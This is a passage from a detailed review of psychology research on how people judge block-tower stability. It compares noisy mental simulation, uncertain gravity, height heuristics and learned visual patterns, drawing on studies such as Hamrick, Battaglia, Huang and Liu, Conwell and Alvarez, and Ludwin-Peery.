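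The two estimates may differ partly because each person in the 2016 study rated a tower only once under a given set of weights, so the measured variance also includes differences between people. Both estimates depend on the assumption that people simulate. They give the number of simulations that would produce the observed spread of answers, but a rule of thumb applied inconsistently could produce a similar spread.

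The close fit in the first experiment is also compatible with people running only one simulation per judgment. Each tower received 78 ratings, six from each of 13 people. If each rating came from one simulation, the average would reflect 78 simulations. The model would then describe the group's average much better than it describes what happens in one person's head on one trial.

### Working backwards from a fall to a weight

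If people can predict how weight affects a tower, they should also be able to work out the weights from what the tower does. Hamrick and colleagues tested this with towers of ten blocks, five in each of two colours, with blocks of one colour ten times as heavy as the others. They chose 20 towers that would fall if one colour was heavy and stand if the other was. Participants watched a tower fall or stay up and then said which colour was heavier.

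The proposed method combines simulation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence. The observer simulates the tower once with each colour as the heavy one, or several times, and asks which assumption makes the actual outcome more likely. As an illustration, suppose that the second cube from the bottom of the four-cube staircase is green and the other three are purple. The staircase stands if green is ten times as heavy and falls if purple is. With the same position errors as before, it stays up in about 25% of simulated runs if green is heavy and about 10% if purple is. For someone with no prior opinion who then sees the tower stand, the probability that green is heavier becomes

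0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10) ≈ 0.7

A second, equally informative tower with the same colours would raise the probability that purple is heavier to nearly 0.9. Seeing the staircase fall would be much less informative, because it falls in about 90% of runs if purple is heavy and in 75% if green is. That alone would raise the probability only to about 0.55.

In the first experiment, the colours changed with every tower, so people had to judge from one example. The 81 people included in the analysis were right 82% of the time. In the second, the colours stayed the same and participants knew it. Accuracy rose as they saw more towers but dropped between the fourteenth and the last. The researchers suspected that people changed their answers because they kept hearing the same question, so they varied how often they asked it in a third experiment with 401 people. The accuracy of people's first answers increased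 with the number of towers they had seen, which showed that they were accumulating evidence, as Bayes' rule requires.

The average choices in the first experiment correlated at 0.93 with the model's probabilities. This is less impressive than it looks, because the correct answer was sometimes one colour and sometimes the other, so any two judges who are usually right will agree closely. A harder test is whether the model gets the same towers wrong as people do, and there the correlation was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. The choice of towers also favoured the model. Hamrick and colleagues started from 6,000 candidates, excluded those for which the model would have given the wrong colour a higher probability, and kept the ones that were most informative according to the model.

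They then replaced the simulator with people's own predictions. Before the weight task, participants had rated how likely each of the 20 towers was to fall, knowing which colour was heavy. When the researchers put these ratings into Bayes' rule, the correlation with people's choices was 0.95, and the correlation with their accuracy rose to 0.60, close to the 0.69 correlation between the accuracy of one half of the participants and that of the other half. The result is good evidence that people use the same knowledge to predict a fall and to infer a weight. It is weaker evidence that this knowledge takes the form of simulation, because the calculation uses only the ratings and would work equally well if people had made them some other way.

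### Judging which block holds a tower up

Mental simulation should also let people judge what would happen in situations that haven't occurred. In Jenga, players take turns pulling blocks out of a tower and try not to bring it down. Zhou, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Mental Jenga*, argue that people judge how much a block contributes to a tower's stability in a similar way, by imagining the tower without the block and seeing what falls.

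Participants saw flat, side-on pictures of red blocks and one black block piled on a table. One group clicked on the red blocks they thought would fall off the table if the black block weren't there. Another group estimated how many would fall, and a third rated how responsible the black block was for the others staying on. The first experiment had 42 piles, made by dropping 20 blocks at random and letting them settle. The second had six hand-built arrangements, each with the black block in seven different places, so that participants could no longer work out the answer from the overall shape.

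The researchers adapted the IPE model by adding noise in three places. They shifted the blocks sideways, as Battaglia and colleagues had done. They gave the blocks above the black one small, roughly upward pushes to imitate the disturbance of removing it. They also altered the direction of collision forces, since nobody can predict exactly how blocks will bounce. They compared this model with a statistical rule based on 12 visible features, such as the height of each block and the number of blocks above the black one.

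In the first experiment, the simulation model's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the share of people who selected each block, compared with 0.76 for the feature rule. People judged 77% of the blocks correctly, compared with 79% for the simulation model and 72% for the feature rule. The share of blocks that one group expected to fall also correlated at 0.84 with how responsible another group held the black block. In the second experiment, none of the features helped predict which blocks people selected once the simulation's predictions were included.

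*Mental Jenga* (2022), the preprint of this work, describes a third experiment in which people judged a single white block. They were right only 61% of the time, and the simulation model did little better, at 63%. As before, how strongly people expected the white block to fall closely matched how much responsibility they gave the black one (a correlation of 0.93). In one exception, people thought the white block had a 53% chance of falling but rated the black block's responsibility at only 18 out of 100. The researchers suggest that the black block seemed less responsible because several other blocks would have been part of the chain of events.

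The main argument for simulation here is that one setting of the simulation model worked well for all three experiments, while no single setting of the feature-based rule did. When Zhou and colleagues fitted the features separately to the responsibility ratings in each experiment, the correlations were 0.84, 0.89 and 0.82, about the same as the simulation model's 0.79, 0.90 and 0.78. But fitting roughly ten weights to 42 scenes makes the rule look better than it is. The most useful features also changed between experiments. The average height of the pile mattered most in the first, and the number of blocks above the black one in the second.

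That success depended heavily on how the researchers modelled the removal of the block. On data held back from the fitting, the full model's predictions correlated at 0.84 with people's answers. The correlation fell to 0.76 without the upward pushes. A version with only position errors reached 0.75, and its average error was the same as the feature rule's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people may imagine the removal differently, and that other kinds of noise might fit equally well.

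The model also wrongly predicts that a block held up only by a counterweight will stay in place when the counterweight is removed, a mistake that people would probably avoid. Participants knew that each pile was stable, but random shifts would make some piles collapse before the black block was gone. To prevent this, the researchers froze every block until something pushed or hit it. Removing a counterweight doesn't push or hit the block it held up, so that block stays frozen. In the three-cube tower described at the beginning, the middle cube falls without the counterweight on top, but the model predicts that it will stay. The same tower shows why Zhou and colleagues distinguish between supporting a block and preventing it from falling. The top cube keeps the middle one from falling, but few people would call that support, because the top cube isn't underneath.

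## How tower height changes the judgment

People tend to expect a tall tower to fall, and they are often right. Every block added to a randomly stacked column creates another joint that can fail, so tall columns stand less often than short ones. But height isn't part of the centre-of-mass rule, so a column of perfectly aligned cubes stands whether it has three cubes or thirty, as long as nothing disturbs it.

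Height matters once something disturbs the tower. A column of n aligned cubes tips over if the ground tilts by more than the angle whose tangent is 1/n, which is 45 degrees for one cube, about 18 for three and about 6 for ten. A low stability rating for a tall, well-balanced column is therefore a mistake if the question is whether it will fall by itself, but reasonable if the person is judging how easily it could be knocked over.

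### Height and simulation in the 2011 experiments

Hamrick and colleagues tested how well height explains people's ratings. All their towers had ten blocks, so height depended only on how the blocks lay and how closely they were piled. The researchers also tested top-heaviness (the height of the tower's centre of mass as a share of the tower's total height) and lean (the distance of the centre of mass from the tower's central axis). They compared all three cues with their noisy simulation, an early form of the IPE model that had position errors but no imagined pushes.

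| Predictor | Correlation with people's ratings | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy simulation | 0.89 | 0.79 (controlling for height) |
| Exact simulation | 0.69 | not reported |
| Height | 0.77 | 0.52 (controlling for the noisy simulation) |
| Top-heaviness | 0.43 | −0.13 (controlling for the noisy simulation) |
| Lean | 0.22 | −0.12 (controlling for the noisy simulation) |

The researchers reversed the sign of the three cues, so a positive value for height means people rated taller towers as less stable. Height matched the ratings at least as well as the correct answers did (0.77 versus 0.69, with overlapping margins of error).

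Height and the noisy simulation partly overlap, because the simulation also predicts more collapses for tall towers. A partial correlation measures what one predictor adds to another. To find it for height, one first works out how far each tower's rating lies above or below what the simulation would lead one to expect, does the same for its height, and then correlates the two sets of differences. In effect, this asks whether people still trust the taller of two towers less when the simulation scores both the same. The formula is

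(r_PH − r_PS × r_HS) / √((1 − r_PS²)(1 − r_HS²))

where P stands for people's ratings, H for height and S for the simulation. The paper doesn't give the correlation between height and the simulation, but a value of about 0.67 reproduces both published partial correlations almost exactly. With that value, the simulation alone accounts for 79% of the variation between towers, and height adds about 6 percentage points. Height alone accounts for 59%, and the simulation adds about 25.

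Hamrick and colleagues conclude that height, but not the other two cues, played some role in the judgments. However, the 0.52 doesn't prove that people follow a separate height rule, because the calculation removes only what this model captures. If people simulate towers in their heads but make larger errors for tall ones than those built into the model, height will still seem to add something. The model certainly missed something, because the ratings of the group without feedback predicted those of the main group better (0.95) than the simulation did (0.89). The simulation matched the group without feedback less well (0.82) than it matched the main group.

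A tower's height gives no information about which way it will fall, so the direction experiment compared simulation with a different cue, the direction of the tower's lean. The simulation's predictions correlated at 0.66 with the answers of nine people, while the direction of lean correlated at only 0.18. The simulation's correlation rose above 0.8 when the researchers left out the 10 to 20 towers whose simulated directions varied most. People also disagreed more with one another about towers whose simulated directions varied more (a correlation of 0.55).

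### Towers of equal height

In another condition, Hamrick and colleagues made all 108 towers 1.6 m tall. Nine people rated each tower four times, with feedback. The noisy simulation's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.76, close to the 0.79 the researchers had calculated by controlling for height statistically.

Someone who judged only by height would have given all these towers the same rating, so people must be able to use something else. They may still use height when it varies, and the result doesn't identify what else they used. The 2011 paper doesn't compare the ratings with any other cue in this condition. Battaglia and colleagues later reported that combinations of geometric cues did worse than simulation on towers of equal height, which makes simulation more plausible but doesn't rule out cues they didn't test.

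The condition also gives little support to the idea that people's simulations are noisy. The exact simulation reached a correlation of 0.73, and the gap of 0.03 between it and the noisy simulation is smaller than the margin of error. In the main experiment, noise had raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.89, perhaps mainly by making the simulation more pessimistic about tall towers. The choice of towers may also explain the small gap, because the researchers used their own model to include clear cases, and the two simulations should mostly agree about those.

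The 2013 paper probably reuses some of these data. Both papers describe 60 ten-block towers that each person judged six times, and they report the same accuracy and the same correlation between the groups with and without feedback. Both also include a follow-up with towers of equal height. The main group had 10 people in 2011 and 13 in 2013, and the correlation with the noisy simulation rose from 0.89 to 0.92. Battaglia and colleagues don't say in the article whether the groups overlap, so it is safer not to treat the two results as independent confirmations. The direction experiments, however, differ in how participants gave their answers.

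### Uncertain gravity

In the IPE model, gravity always points straight down, and the uncertainty comes from block positions and outside forces. Huang and Liu propose that people are uncertain about the direction of gravity. In their account, the mind represents this direction as a bell-shaped distribution around the vertical, and each simulation draws one direction from it for the whole tower.

The researchers measured the spread by showing ten people unstable ten-block stacks. The camera circled each stack, participants had a second to imagine the collapse, and the stack then fell under gravity tilted by 0 to 45 degrees. Participants said whether the collapse looked normal. They accepted 91% of the collapses when there was no tilt, and gradually fewer as the tilt increased, with about half accepted at 20 degrees. The best-fitting bell curve had a standard deviation of 19.9 degrees, and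 the values for individuals ranged from 11.1 to 37.1 degrees.

The researchers put this spread into a simulator and compared the results with the stability ratings from their other group of participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, those ratings averaged 0.31 lower than the results of an exact simulation. Uncertain gravity reduced the difference to 0.04, which could be due to chance, but raised the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.75. The agreement in the average is more impressive because Huang and Liu had measured the spread in a different task and didn't adjust it to fit the ratings.

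Uncertain gravity affects tall towers more because of their geometry. Suppose that the combined centre of the blocks above a joint is at height h above the joint and a distance m inside the edge. If gravity leans towards that edge by an angle θ, the blocks tip when

h × tan θ > m

A single cube on the ground has to lean more than 45 degrees to topple, because its centre of mass is half a cube width above the ground and half a cube width from the edge of its base. In a column of ten aligned cubes, the centre of mass is still half a cube width from the edge but five cube widths up, so a lean of 6 degrees is enough.

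To test the link, Huang and Liu generated ten-block stacks of many heights and simulated them with uncertain and with exact gravity. Uncertainty lowered the predicted stability at every height, and by more for taller stacks. This comparison between two simulators shows that uncertain gravity would produce a height bias, but not that people's bias is the same size. Their evidence from people is only a simpler demonstration, in which participants usually picked the shape with the largest base as the most stable, although all the shapes would have stood.

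### What the reviewers doubted

The journal eLife published the reviewers' reports along with the article. Its assessment calls the evidence "generally solid", but all three reviewers questioned where the uncertainty comes from. One pointed out that people may imagine gusts of wind or bumps to the table. Tilted gravity affects a stack much like vertical gravity combined with a steady sideways force, which at 20 degrees is 36% of each block's weight. Huang and Liu concede that the two accounts are mathematically equivalent, and they defend theirs with further evidence:

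- **No preferred direction.** Participants tolerated tilts equally in every horizontal direction. Huang and Liu think that someone who imagined wind would expect it from a particular side. But people could imagine pushes from any side, as the IPE model does.
- **A wall.** They told three participants that a wall on one side of the scene would block the wind, and the answers didn't become lopsided. Three people is a very small group, and a wall doesn't rule out a bump to the table.
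- **An upside-down scene.** When the whole scene was inverted, the spread was 17.2 degrees, and each person's value closely matched their value for the upright scene (a correlation of 0.91). The researchers argue that an unfamiliar view should have made perception worse and the spread larger. However, people may simply differ in how odd a collapse has to look before they call it abnormal, and a lenient person would probably be lenient in both scenes.

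Another reviewer objected that a collapse under tilted gravity may look normal because viewers misjudge the blocks' depth, weight or friction. This is a serious problem for the measurement, because failing to notice a tilt is different from believing that gravity is tilted. In reply, Huang and Liu showed pairs of stacks to three people, who noticed even small changes in the blocks' positions. But every block could move, and a person can notice that something has changed without knowing exactly where each block is.

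The same reviewer proposed a thought experiment with a single tall block on a level floor. The theory predicts that people will give it some chance of falling on its own, and the reviewer was confident that most people wouldn't. Huang and Liu answered that a needle standing on end does look likely to fall, and that models with imagined pushes make the same prediction. The disagreement may be partly about wording. The reviewer argued that people are more likely to imagine a disturbance when asked how "stable" something is than when asked whether it will fall if nobody touches it.

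Huang and Liu also wrote a program that started with every direction of gravity equally likely and learned from simulated stacks of 2 to 15 blocks. It ended with a spread of 21.6 degrees, close to the human value. But training on stacks with more blocks narrowed the spread, so the match depends on which stacks the researchers chose. They accept that the program doesn't show how people acquire their intuitions, only that uncertainty about gravity can arise without outside disturbances. After the revisions, one reviewer still found imagined outside forces "difficult to rule out".

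### Telling the explanations apart

Position errors, uncertain gravity and a rule of thumb about height all make tall towers seem less stable, but for different reasons and to different degrees. The table gives illustrative calculations for columns of aligned cubes, all of which would stand. The position errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 cube widths and occur in one horizontal direction, as in the earlier staircase examples. Gravity tilts to either side, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

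| Height in cubes | Stack falls, position errors | Solid block of the same height falls, position errors | Stack or solid block falls, uncertain gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0% | 18% |
| 3 | 12% | 0% | 36% |
| 5 | 16% | 0% | 57% |
| 10 | 24% | 0% | 78% |

With position errors alone, a taller stack falls more often because it has more joints. The increase is modest because averaging the positions of the blocks above a joint partly cancels their errors. A solid block has no joints, so it never falls. In the full IPE model it would sometimes fall, because that model also includes small pushes.

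Position errors would have a much larger effect if people judged each block's position relative to the block below, because an error low in the tower would then shift everything above it. With the same typical error between neighbouring cubes, the bottom joint of a ten-cube column would fail in about 35% of runs instead of 2%. People who simulated this way would seem to rely on height even after a researcher controlled for the standard model's predictions.

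None of these experiments asks the same people to judge towers that differ in height but have the same margin of balance. In the main MIT experiment, height and balance varied together, and in the equal-height condition height didn't vary at all. Three changes to an aligned column would help to separate the explanations:

- **Cutting a solid block into a stack.** The height stays the same while the number of joints increases. Only position errors predict that people will trust the stack less than the solid block.
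- **Stretching the blocks.** If three cubes become twice as tall but no wider, the number of joints and the margins stay the same. Position errors still predict a collapse in 12% of runs, while uncertain gravity raises the figure from 36% to 64%. A height rule also predicts lower ratings.
- **Moving the weight.** Suppose that one of three cubes is visibly ten times as heavy as the others. With uncertain gravity, the column falls in about 18% of runs if the heavy cube is at the bottom and 53% if it is on top. Position errors predict almost no difference, and a rule based on height or slenderness predicts none.

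Distinguishing uncertainty about gravity from imagined pushes is harder, because both can produce the same pattern of falls. A test has to change how likely a push seems without changing the tower. Huang and Liu suggest comparing an enclosed indoor scene with an outdoor one. If people imagine wind, they should tolerate odd collapses more outdoors, whereas uncertainty about gravity should be the same in both places.

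## Whether people need simulation to judge a tower

A viewer who can see how far each block is shifted in a column of equal blocks could apply the centre-of-mass rule without imagining any motion. People might therefore learn from experience to see which arrangements are unstable, much as they learn to recognise a cat. Judging towers this way could be far more accurate than using a rule of thumb about height. Psychologists have tested the idea with neural networks built to recognise images.

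### Networks that learned something else first

Conwell and Alvarez (2018), in *Modeling the Intuitive Physics of Stability Judgments*, generated columns of two to five equal cubes. They shifted the cubes only sideways and placed the camera directly in front of the test towers, so every offset was fully visible. People correctly judged 87% of the two-block towers and 82% of the five-block towers.

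Conwell and Alvarez took VGG16, a network already trained to name objects in photographs, and trained it further on 100,000 pictures of three-block towers labelled stable or unstable. It correctly judged 91% of new three-block towers and did only slightly worse with two, four or five blocks. But because it was trained on so many labelled towers, its success doesn't show that general visual features are enough to judge stability.

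Conwell and colleagues removed most of this training in 2019. They used two versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. One had been trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the other to compress pictures of block towers into 128 numbers from which another network could rebuild the picture. The researchers left both networks unchanged and added a simple classifier, which chooses "stable" or "unstable" from a weighted sum of the network's outputs. Only the classifier was trained on correct answers about stability. With either network, it was about as accurate as people, and its accuracy also dropped as the towers got larger.

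So a network trained for another purpose can contain enough information about stability for a weighted sum to extract it. That makes the pattern account possible, but people may still judge towers another way.

Agreement between people and networks is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 2018 study, each person's answers correlated on average at 0.76 with the average of everyone else's, and the network's answers correlated at 0.66 with people's. If half the towers stand, the answers of a judge who judges 85% of them correctly correlate at about 0.70 with the correct answers. Because people's average answer follows the correct one closely, a network could come near 0.66 even if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs.

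### The cue that predicts people best

To find out what the answers depended on, the researchers calculated 12 features from the positions of the blocks.

| Feature | What it measures | Does it settle whether the tower stands? |
|---|---|---|
| Configural deviation (mean and maximum) | distance from a block's centre to the combined centre of all the blocks above it | the maximum does, the mean doesn't |
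| Local deviation (mean and maximum) | distance from a block's centre to that of the next block | only with two blocks |
| Global deviation (mean and maximum) | distance from a block's centre to the centre of the whole tower | no |
| Unstable joints (number and percentage) | joints that fail the centre-of-mass rule | yes |
| Width and height | overall size of the tower | no |
| Alignment distance | how far the blocks must move to line up perfectly | no |
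| Distance to stability | how far the blocks must move for the tower to stand | yes |

The maximum configural deviation predicted people's answers best in 2018 and in seven of the eight analyses in 2019. In the 2018 data, when a "stable" and an "unstable" answer are picked at random, the tower judged unstable has the larger maximum deviation roughly 94% of the time.

This feature applies the centre-of-mass rule to the worst joint, and its match with people's answers is strong evidence against some cruder strategies. A rule that compares only neighbouring blocks would correctly judge roughly 85% of the towers for which Conwell and colleagues published measurements, so accuracy alone would hardly distinguish it from people. In one six-block tower from that sample, no neighbouring blocks are offset by more than 0.47 widths, yet the worst joint is at 0.67, well past the limit of 0.5. People's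 answers follow the worst-joint value more closely than the largest offset between neighbours. The study provides much less evidence about height, because the cubes were all the same size and each person in 2019 saw towers with only one number of blocks, so each person's towers were all the same height.

But the finding doesn't count against simulation, because a simulated tower also falls more often when its worst joint is further past the limit. Errors in the blocks' positions make this change gradual, as it is in people's answers. Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2019 article reports how well a noisy simulation predicts the same judgments. Calling the feature visual also settles little, because computing it means averaging the positions of the relevant blocks and comparing the result with an edge, which is effectively a physical calculation.

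The networks didn't all rely on the same information. The mean configural deviation best predicted the 2018 network's answers. It can mislead, because the six-block tower above has a mean of 0.30, lower than the 0.34 of a three-block tower that stands. Conwell and Alvarez speculate that the most displaced part of a tower attracts people's attention and helps them ignore the rest. In 2019 the maximum deviation best predicted both networks' answers in six of the eight analyses.

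### Which way a tilted object falls

Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco investigated which geometric feature people use to judge stability (*Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability*, 2024). They showed adults and children aged 5 to 7 a single object tilted at the edge of a table. Every object was unstable, and participants chose whether it would fall to the ground or back onto the table.

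A tilted object tips over once its centre of mass passes the edge it is pivoting on. If the material is even, the centre of mass is at the centroid, the average position of the object's volume. A symmetrical object of even material reaches its critical angle when the tangent of the tilt equals half the base width divided by the height of the centroid. A solid cone therefore has the same critical angle as a solid cylinder with the same base and half the height, because a cone's centroid is a quarter of the way up and a cylinder's is halfway.

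Liu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to separate the centroid from height. In one experiment, two objects had equal bases and critical angles but different heights. Adults' estimates of the two critical angles differed by 0.9 degrees and children's by 0.2 degrees, and either difference could be due to chance. In another experiment, the objects had the same height and base but different centroids, which made their critical angles differ by 8.5 degrees. Adults' estimates differed by 3.8 degrees, while children's showed no reliable difference, perhaps because children locate the centroid less precisely.

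The researchers also built four models, each using one feature of the object: its centroid, its height, the width of its base or the ratio of its top to its bottom. They trained each model on ten objects and tested it on an eleventh. Together the four models accounted for 88% of the variation in adults' answers and 83% in children's. ResNet-50, which is larger than ResNet-18, had been trained to classify photographs. With the same kind of classifier added on top, it accounted for 80% of the variation for adults and 69% for children.

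These percentages don show an important failure by ResNet-50. Its estimates for the two objects with equal critical angles were 8.4 degrees apart, while the centroid model, like people, treated them almost identically. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network relied too much on height. Height and centroid usually changed together across all the objects, and about 94% of the variation in adults' answers that the two models explained was explained by both. The specially designed pairs are therefore better evidence than the overall fits.

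People expected objects to fall to the ground at smaller tilts than they really would, which Liu and colleagues call a "safe-side bias". None of the models reproduced it, and they erred slightly in the opposite direction. Random errors in a simulation wouldn't explain the bias by themselves, because at the critical angle they should tip the object each way about equally often. An earlier study by Cholewiak and colleagues found no significant link between how people located centroids and how they judged critical angles. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to a small sample and to different biases in the two tasks.

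A tilted object resembles a tower with a single joint. To judge two stacked cubes, a viewer only has to find the centroid of the upper one. A ten-cube column has nine joints, each with its own group of blocks above it, so the centroid of the whole tower is not enough. The viewer has to find nine combined centroids or know which joint to check. A tower's blocks can also slide and separate as they fall, whereas a tilted object stays in one piece. *Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task* (2025) observes that studies of how individuals behave have mostly used tilted objects, while studies of performance have used towers, so the two lines of research rarely overlap. Liu and colleagues accept that simulation may help people judge several objects, or objects with unexpected weights.

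### What a simulation would cost

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argue that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning, though they don't deny that people sometimes simulate. A ten-block tower has 60 degrees of freedom, since each block can move in three directions and turn about three axes. A physics engine has to update all the blocks together, because a force at one end of the tower can affect the other. With the settings of the 2011 MIT study, simulating two seconds of collapse takes 3,000 such updates, and the simulation has to run again for every new set of position errors.

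People often need much less than a simulation to predict what objects will do. If someone shakes a closed box full of objects, anyone can say that the objects are still inside without tracking any of them. Davis and Marcus also cite an experiment in which people predicted which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first. When the layout let the ball reach only one target, people answered much earlier than a simulation model predicted.

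Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, in *Mind Games* (2017), reply that a mental engine would use the same kinds of shortcuts as a video game. Game engines don't calculate the motion of objects at rest, which programmers call "sleeping", until something hits them or their support moves. They also replace complicated shapes with simple ones when checking for collisions. With these shortcuts, mental simulation would need less computation and would make some of the mistakes people make. For instance, a balancing-bird toy looks as if it should tip over because a simplified outline with evenly spread weight puts its centre of mass in the wrong place.

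*Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea that people represent objects as simplified shapes. Participants were worse at noticing a small addition inside an object's hollow than a matching change on a part that stuck out, as if they had mentally filled in the hollow.

Neither shortcut helps much with an ordinary block tower. A rectangular block has no hollows to fill, so simplifying its shape saves no work and causes no errors. Letting blocks sleep would save work if someone bumped one end of a table, but if every block in an unstable tower started asleep, the tower would never fall. The mind would first have to check which blocks lack support, and for a single column it could do that with the centre-of-mass rule alone. Running only a few simulations, or stopping each one as soon as the tower clearly tips, would save more work.

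### Which tasks, and which mistakes

Davis and Marcus also point to physical problems that people solve badly. A plank balanced on a block with weights on either side obeys the same laws as a tower, and the MIT program for random towers would occasionally build one. Yet people make systematic mistakes about balance beams, and Davis and Marcus argue that misjudging the positions of the objects can't explain these mistakes. People are also bad at drawing the path a pendulum's weight would take if someone cut the string, but much better at placing a bucket to catch it.

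*Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* attributes such contrasts to the task people have to perform. Simulationists explain the curved-tube errors the same way. Davis and Marcus answer that the theory makes no general predictions until it specifies which tasks use simulation. They have a point, because without that specification a researcher can credit every success to simulation and attribute every failure to another system. Mixing balance beams and towers in one experiment, and asking the same question about each, would be a fairer test than comparing separate experiments.

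In a later paper, *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (2021), Davis, Marcus, Ludwin-Peery and Gureckis also criticize how researchers choose problems, which they call "drawing the target around the arrow". Battaglia and colleagues had introduced their theory with everyday examples such as stacked dishes, a branch under a child's weight and an overloaded grocery bag, but tested it on rectangular blocks. The critics write that no physics engine can predict when the bag will tear.

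The range of tests has since grown. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists fluids, friction, soft bodies and fabrics among the situations in which the simulation approach has captured people's reasoning. This wider range answers the criticism that the tests were too narrow better than the criticism that they were selected to suit simulation, because researchers can still favour materials that physics engines handle well. The criticism about selection also applies to the rival account, since equal cubes shifted in one direction suit a centroid calculation as well as they suit an engine.

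Davis and colleagues also have doubts about learned patterns. Someone who sees an open cup of coffee on an unstable tower can predict both the collapse and the spill. A network that has learned about towers and spills separately may not be able to combine the two, whereas an engine that covers blocks and liquids can simulate the whole scene. Simulationists make a similar argument from the MIT experiments, where one model with the same noise settings predicted both whether a tower would fall and in which direction. The 2018 network transferred to towers of other sizes, but it could not answer a new question. Researchers could train another classifier for that, but people managed the bumped-table task after only a few examples.

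### Probabilities that no simulation should produce

A more direct objection is that people commit the conjunction fallacy, rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020) showed 100 people pictures of towers with five or six blocks. Dark blocks were heavy, pale ones were light, and a red block could be either. On average, people rated the chance that the tower would stay up at 40.0%, and the chance that the red block was heavy and the tower would stay up at 44.8%.

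If people count outcomes across simulations, this shouldn't happen. Suppose someone runs ten simulations, and in four of them the red block is heavy and the tower stands. Then the tower stands in at least four. A person who runs new simulations for each question might, by chance, get a higher count for "the red block is heavy and the tower stands" than for "the tower stands", but these errors should cancel out over many people and towers.

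The researchers found a larger effect with a cannonball flying towards a falling sphere. People gave the sphere a 37.4% chance of landing on grass, but a 44.7% chance of being hit and then landing on grass. The same effect appeared in a second experiment with 180 people and three different wordings. The researchers didn't vary the wording this way for towers, so some people may have judged how likely the tower was to stand *if* the red block was heavy. Ludwin-Peery et al. argue that answers to that question would have been well above 50%, which is plausible but depends on how people judged those four towers. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some kinds of scenes but not others.

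Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, propose that people sometimes leave out an object that the question doesn't mention. Asked only where the sphere will land, a person may forget to simulate the cannonball. If H means that the cannonball hits the sphere, G that the sphere lands on grass, and s is the probability of including the cannonball, then the judged probability of G is

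s × [p(H) × p(G if H) + (1 − p(H)) × p(G if not H)] + (1 − s) × p(G if not H)

Suppose that a hit has a probability of 0.8, and that the sphere lands on grass 90% of the time after a hit but only 10% of the time otherwise, because it is above a hole. The probability of a hit followed by grass is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the true probability of grass is 0.74. But if people include the cannonball only 87% of the time, they judge the probability of grass to be about 0.66. They then commit the fallacy, because they judge grass to be less likely than a hit followed by grass.

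Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes. On average, people didn't commit the fallacy across all the scenes, but they did in the scenes most like the original ones. With s set to 0.87, the value that fitted best, the model's predictions for the size of the effect correlated at 0.91 with people's answers. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and the model explains why people make the error in some scenes but not others. However, the researchers took the other probabilities in the formula from people's own ratings, so the fit supports the idea that people leave out the cannonball, but not that they arrived at those ratings by simulation.

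The explanation also doesn't transfer easily to towers, because leaving out the red block, unlike forgetting a cannonball, would change the tower. Perhaps people assume the block is light unless the question mentions its weight. That would produce the fallacy for towers that need a heavy red block to stand, but not for those that stand only if it is light. Bass and colleagues leave other kinds of scenes, including towers, to future work. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues suggest that the theory could also be saved if people simulate but combine the results in a biased way.

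*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), by the same group, reports that people making predictions often lose track of which object is which and put physical events in the wrong order. Davis and colleagues report that people struggle to follow ten objects, the number of blocks in an MIT tower, and often miss the addition or removal of one or two. These limits are a problem for the idea that people simulate the whole tower, but less so for the idea that they simulate only the part about to fall.

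Recent work tends to combine the accounts. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) argues that simulation explains many of people's judgments and errors, but not all of their behaviour in demanding or unfamiliar conditions, where they may use mental shortcuts. A combined theory fits more of the evidence almost by definition, so its value depends on whether it can predict when people will switch between simulation and shortcuts.

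### Where the predictions differ

| Finding | Learned visual pattern | Noisy simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers follow the worst joint of a column | explains it | explains it |
| People disregard height when two tilted objects have the same critical angle | explains it if the pattern captures the centroid | explains it |
| Ratings change when heavy and light blocks swap places | only if people have learned a pattern that includes weight | explains it |
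| People predict which blocks a bump will knock off | needs a new pattern | explains it with the same simulator |
| A tower with a heavy red block seems likelier to stand than the tower alone | allows the error but doesn't predict it | rules it out, unless people simulate only in part or combine the results badly |

Columns of equal cubes could distinguish between the accounts better if researchers chose them for that purpose. Take two three-cube columns in which the combined centre of the upper two cubes is 0.45 widths to the side of the bottom cube's centre. In the first, the upper cubes are aligned. In the second, the top cube is also 0.45 widths to the side of the middle one. Both columns stand, and the largest offset at any joint is the same in each. With the position errors used in the earlier staircase examples, the first falls in about 46% of simulated runs and the second in about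 67%, because the second has two joints that can easily fail. Someone who looks only at the worst joint should rate the columns equally stable. But someone who judges by the average joint would rate the first more stable, as simulation does, so the test can exclude only some versions of the pattern account.

Another test would change what people know without changing the picture. After judging some columns, participants would learn that the black cubes are ten times as heavy as the white ones, and then judge the same columns again without feedback. Participants who relied on a visual pattern learned from blocks of equal weight would give the same answers as before. If their answers immediately changed in the right direction, they must be using knowledge about weight, but they could still be calculating a weighted centre of mass instead of simulating a fall.

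Response times could help with that last distinction. A full simulation should take longer when there is more motion to follow, but Liu and colleagues found no difference in response times between long and short distances. People did take longer with larger angular distances, though those trials may have been harder. With towers, researchers could put the same unstable stack on a low table and a high one and ask people on which side most of the blocks will reach the floor. The tower tips equally clearly in both scenes, so only people who follow the blocks all the way down should take longer with the high table.

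## Attention, memory and brain activity when people see towers

In nearly all the experiments so far, participants answered a question about physics, which may have prompted them to simulate a fall or look for a rule. Other researchers measure how fast people find a picture or how accurately they remember it, without mentioning stability. Kimberly Wong, a psychologist at Yale University, explains in *Seeing Intuitive Physics* that people can't deliberately control such measures, and that in some tasks they would do better by ignoring the physics. If stability still affects the results, people must have perceived it without trying.

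### Noticing instability

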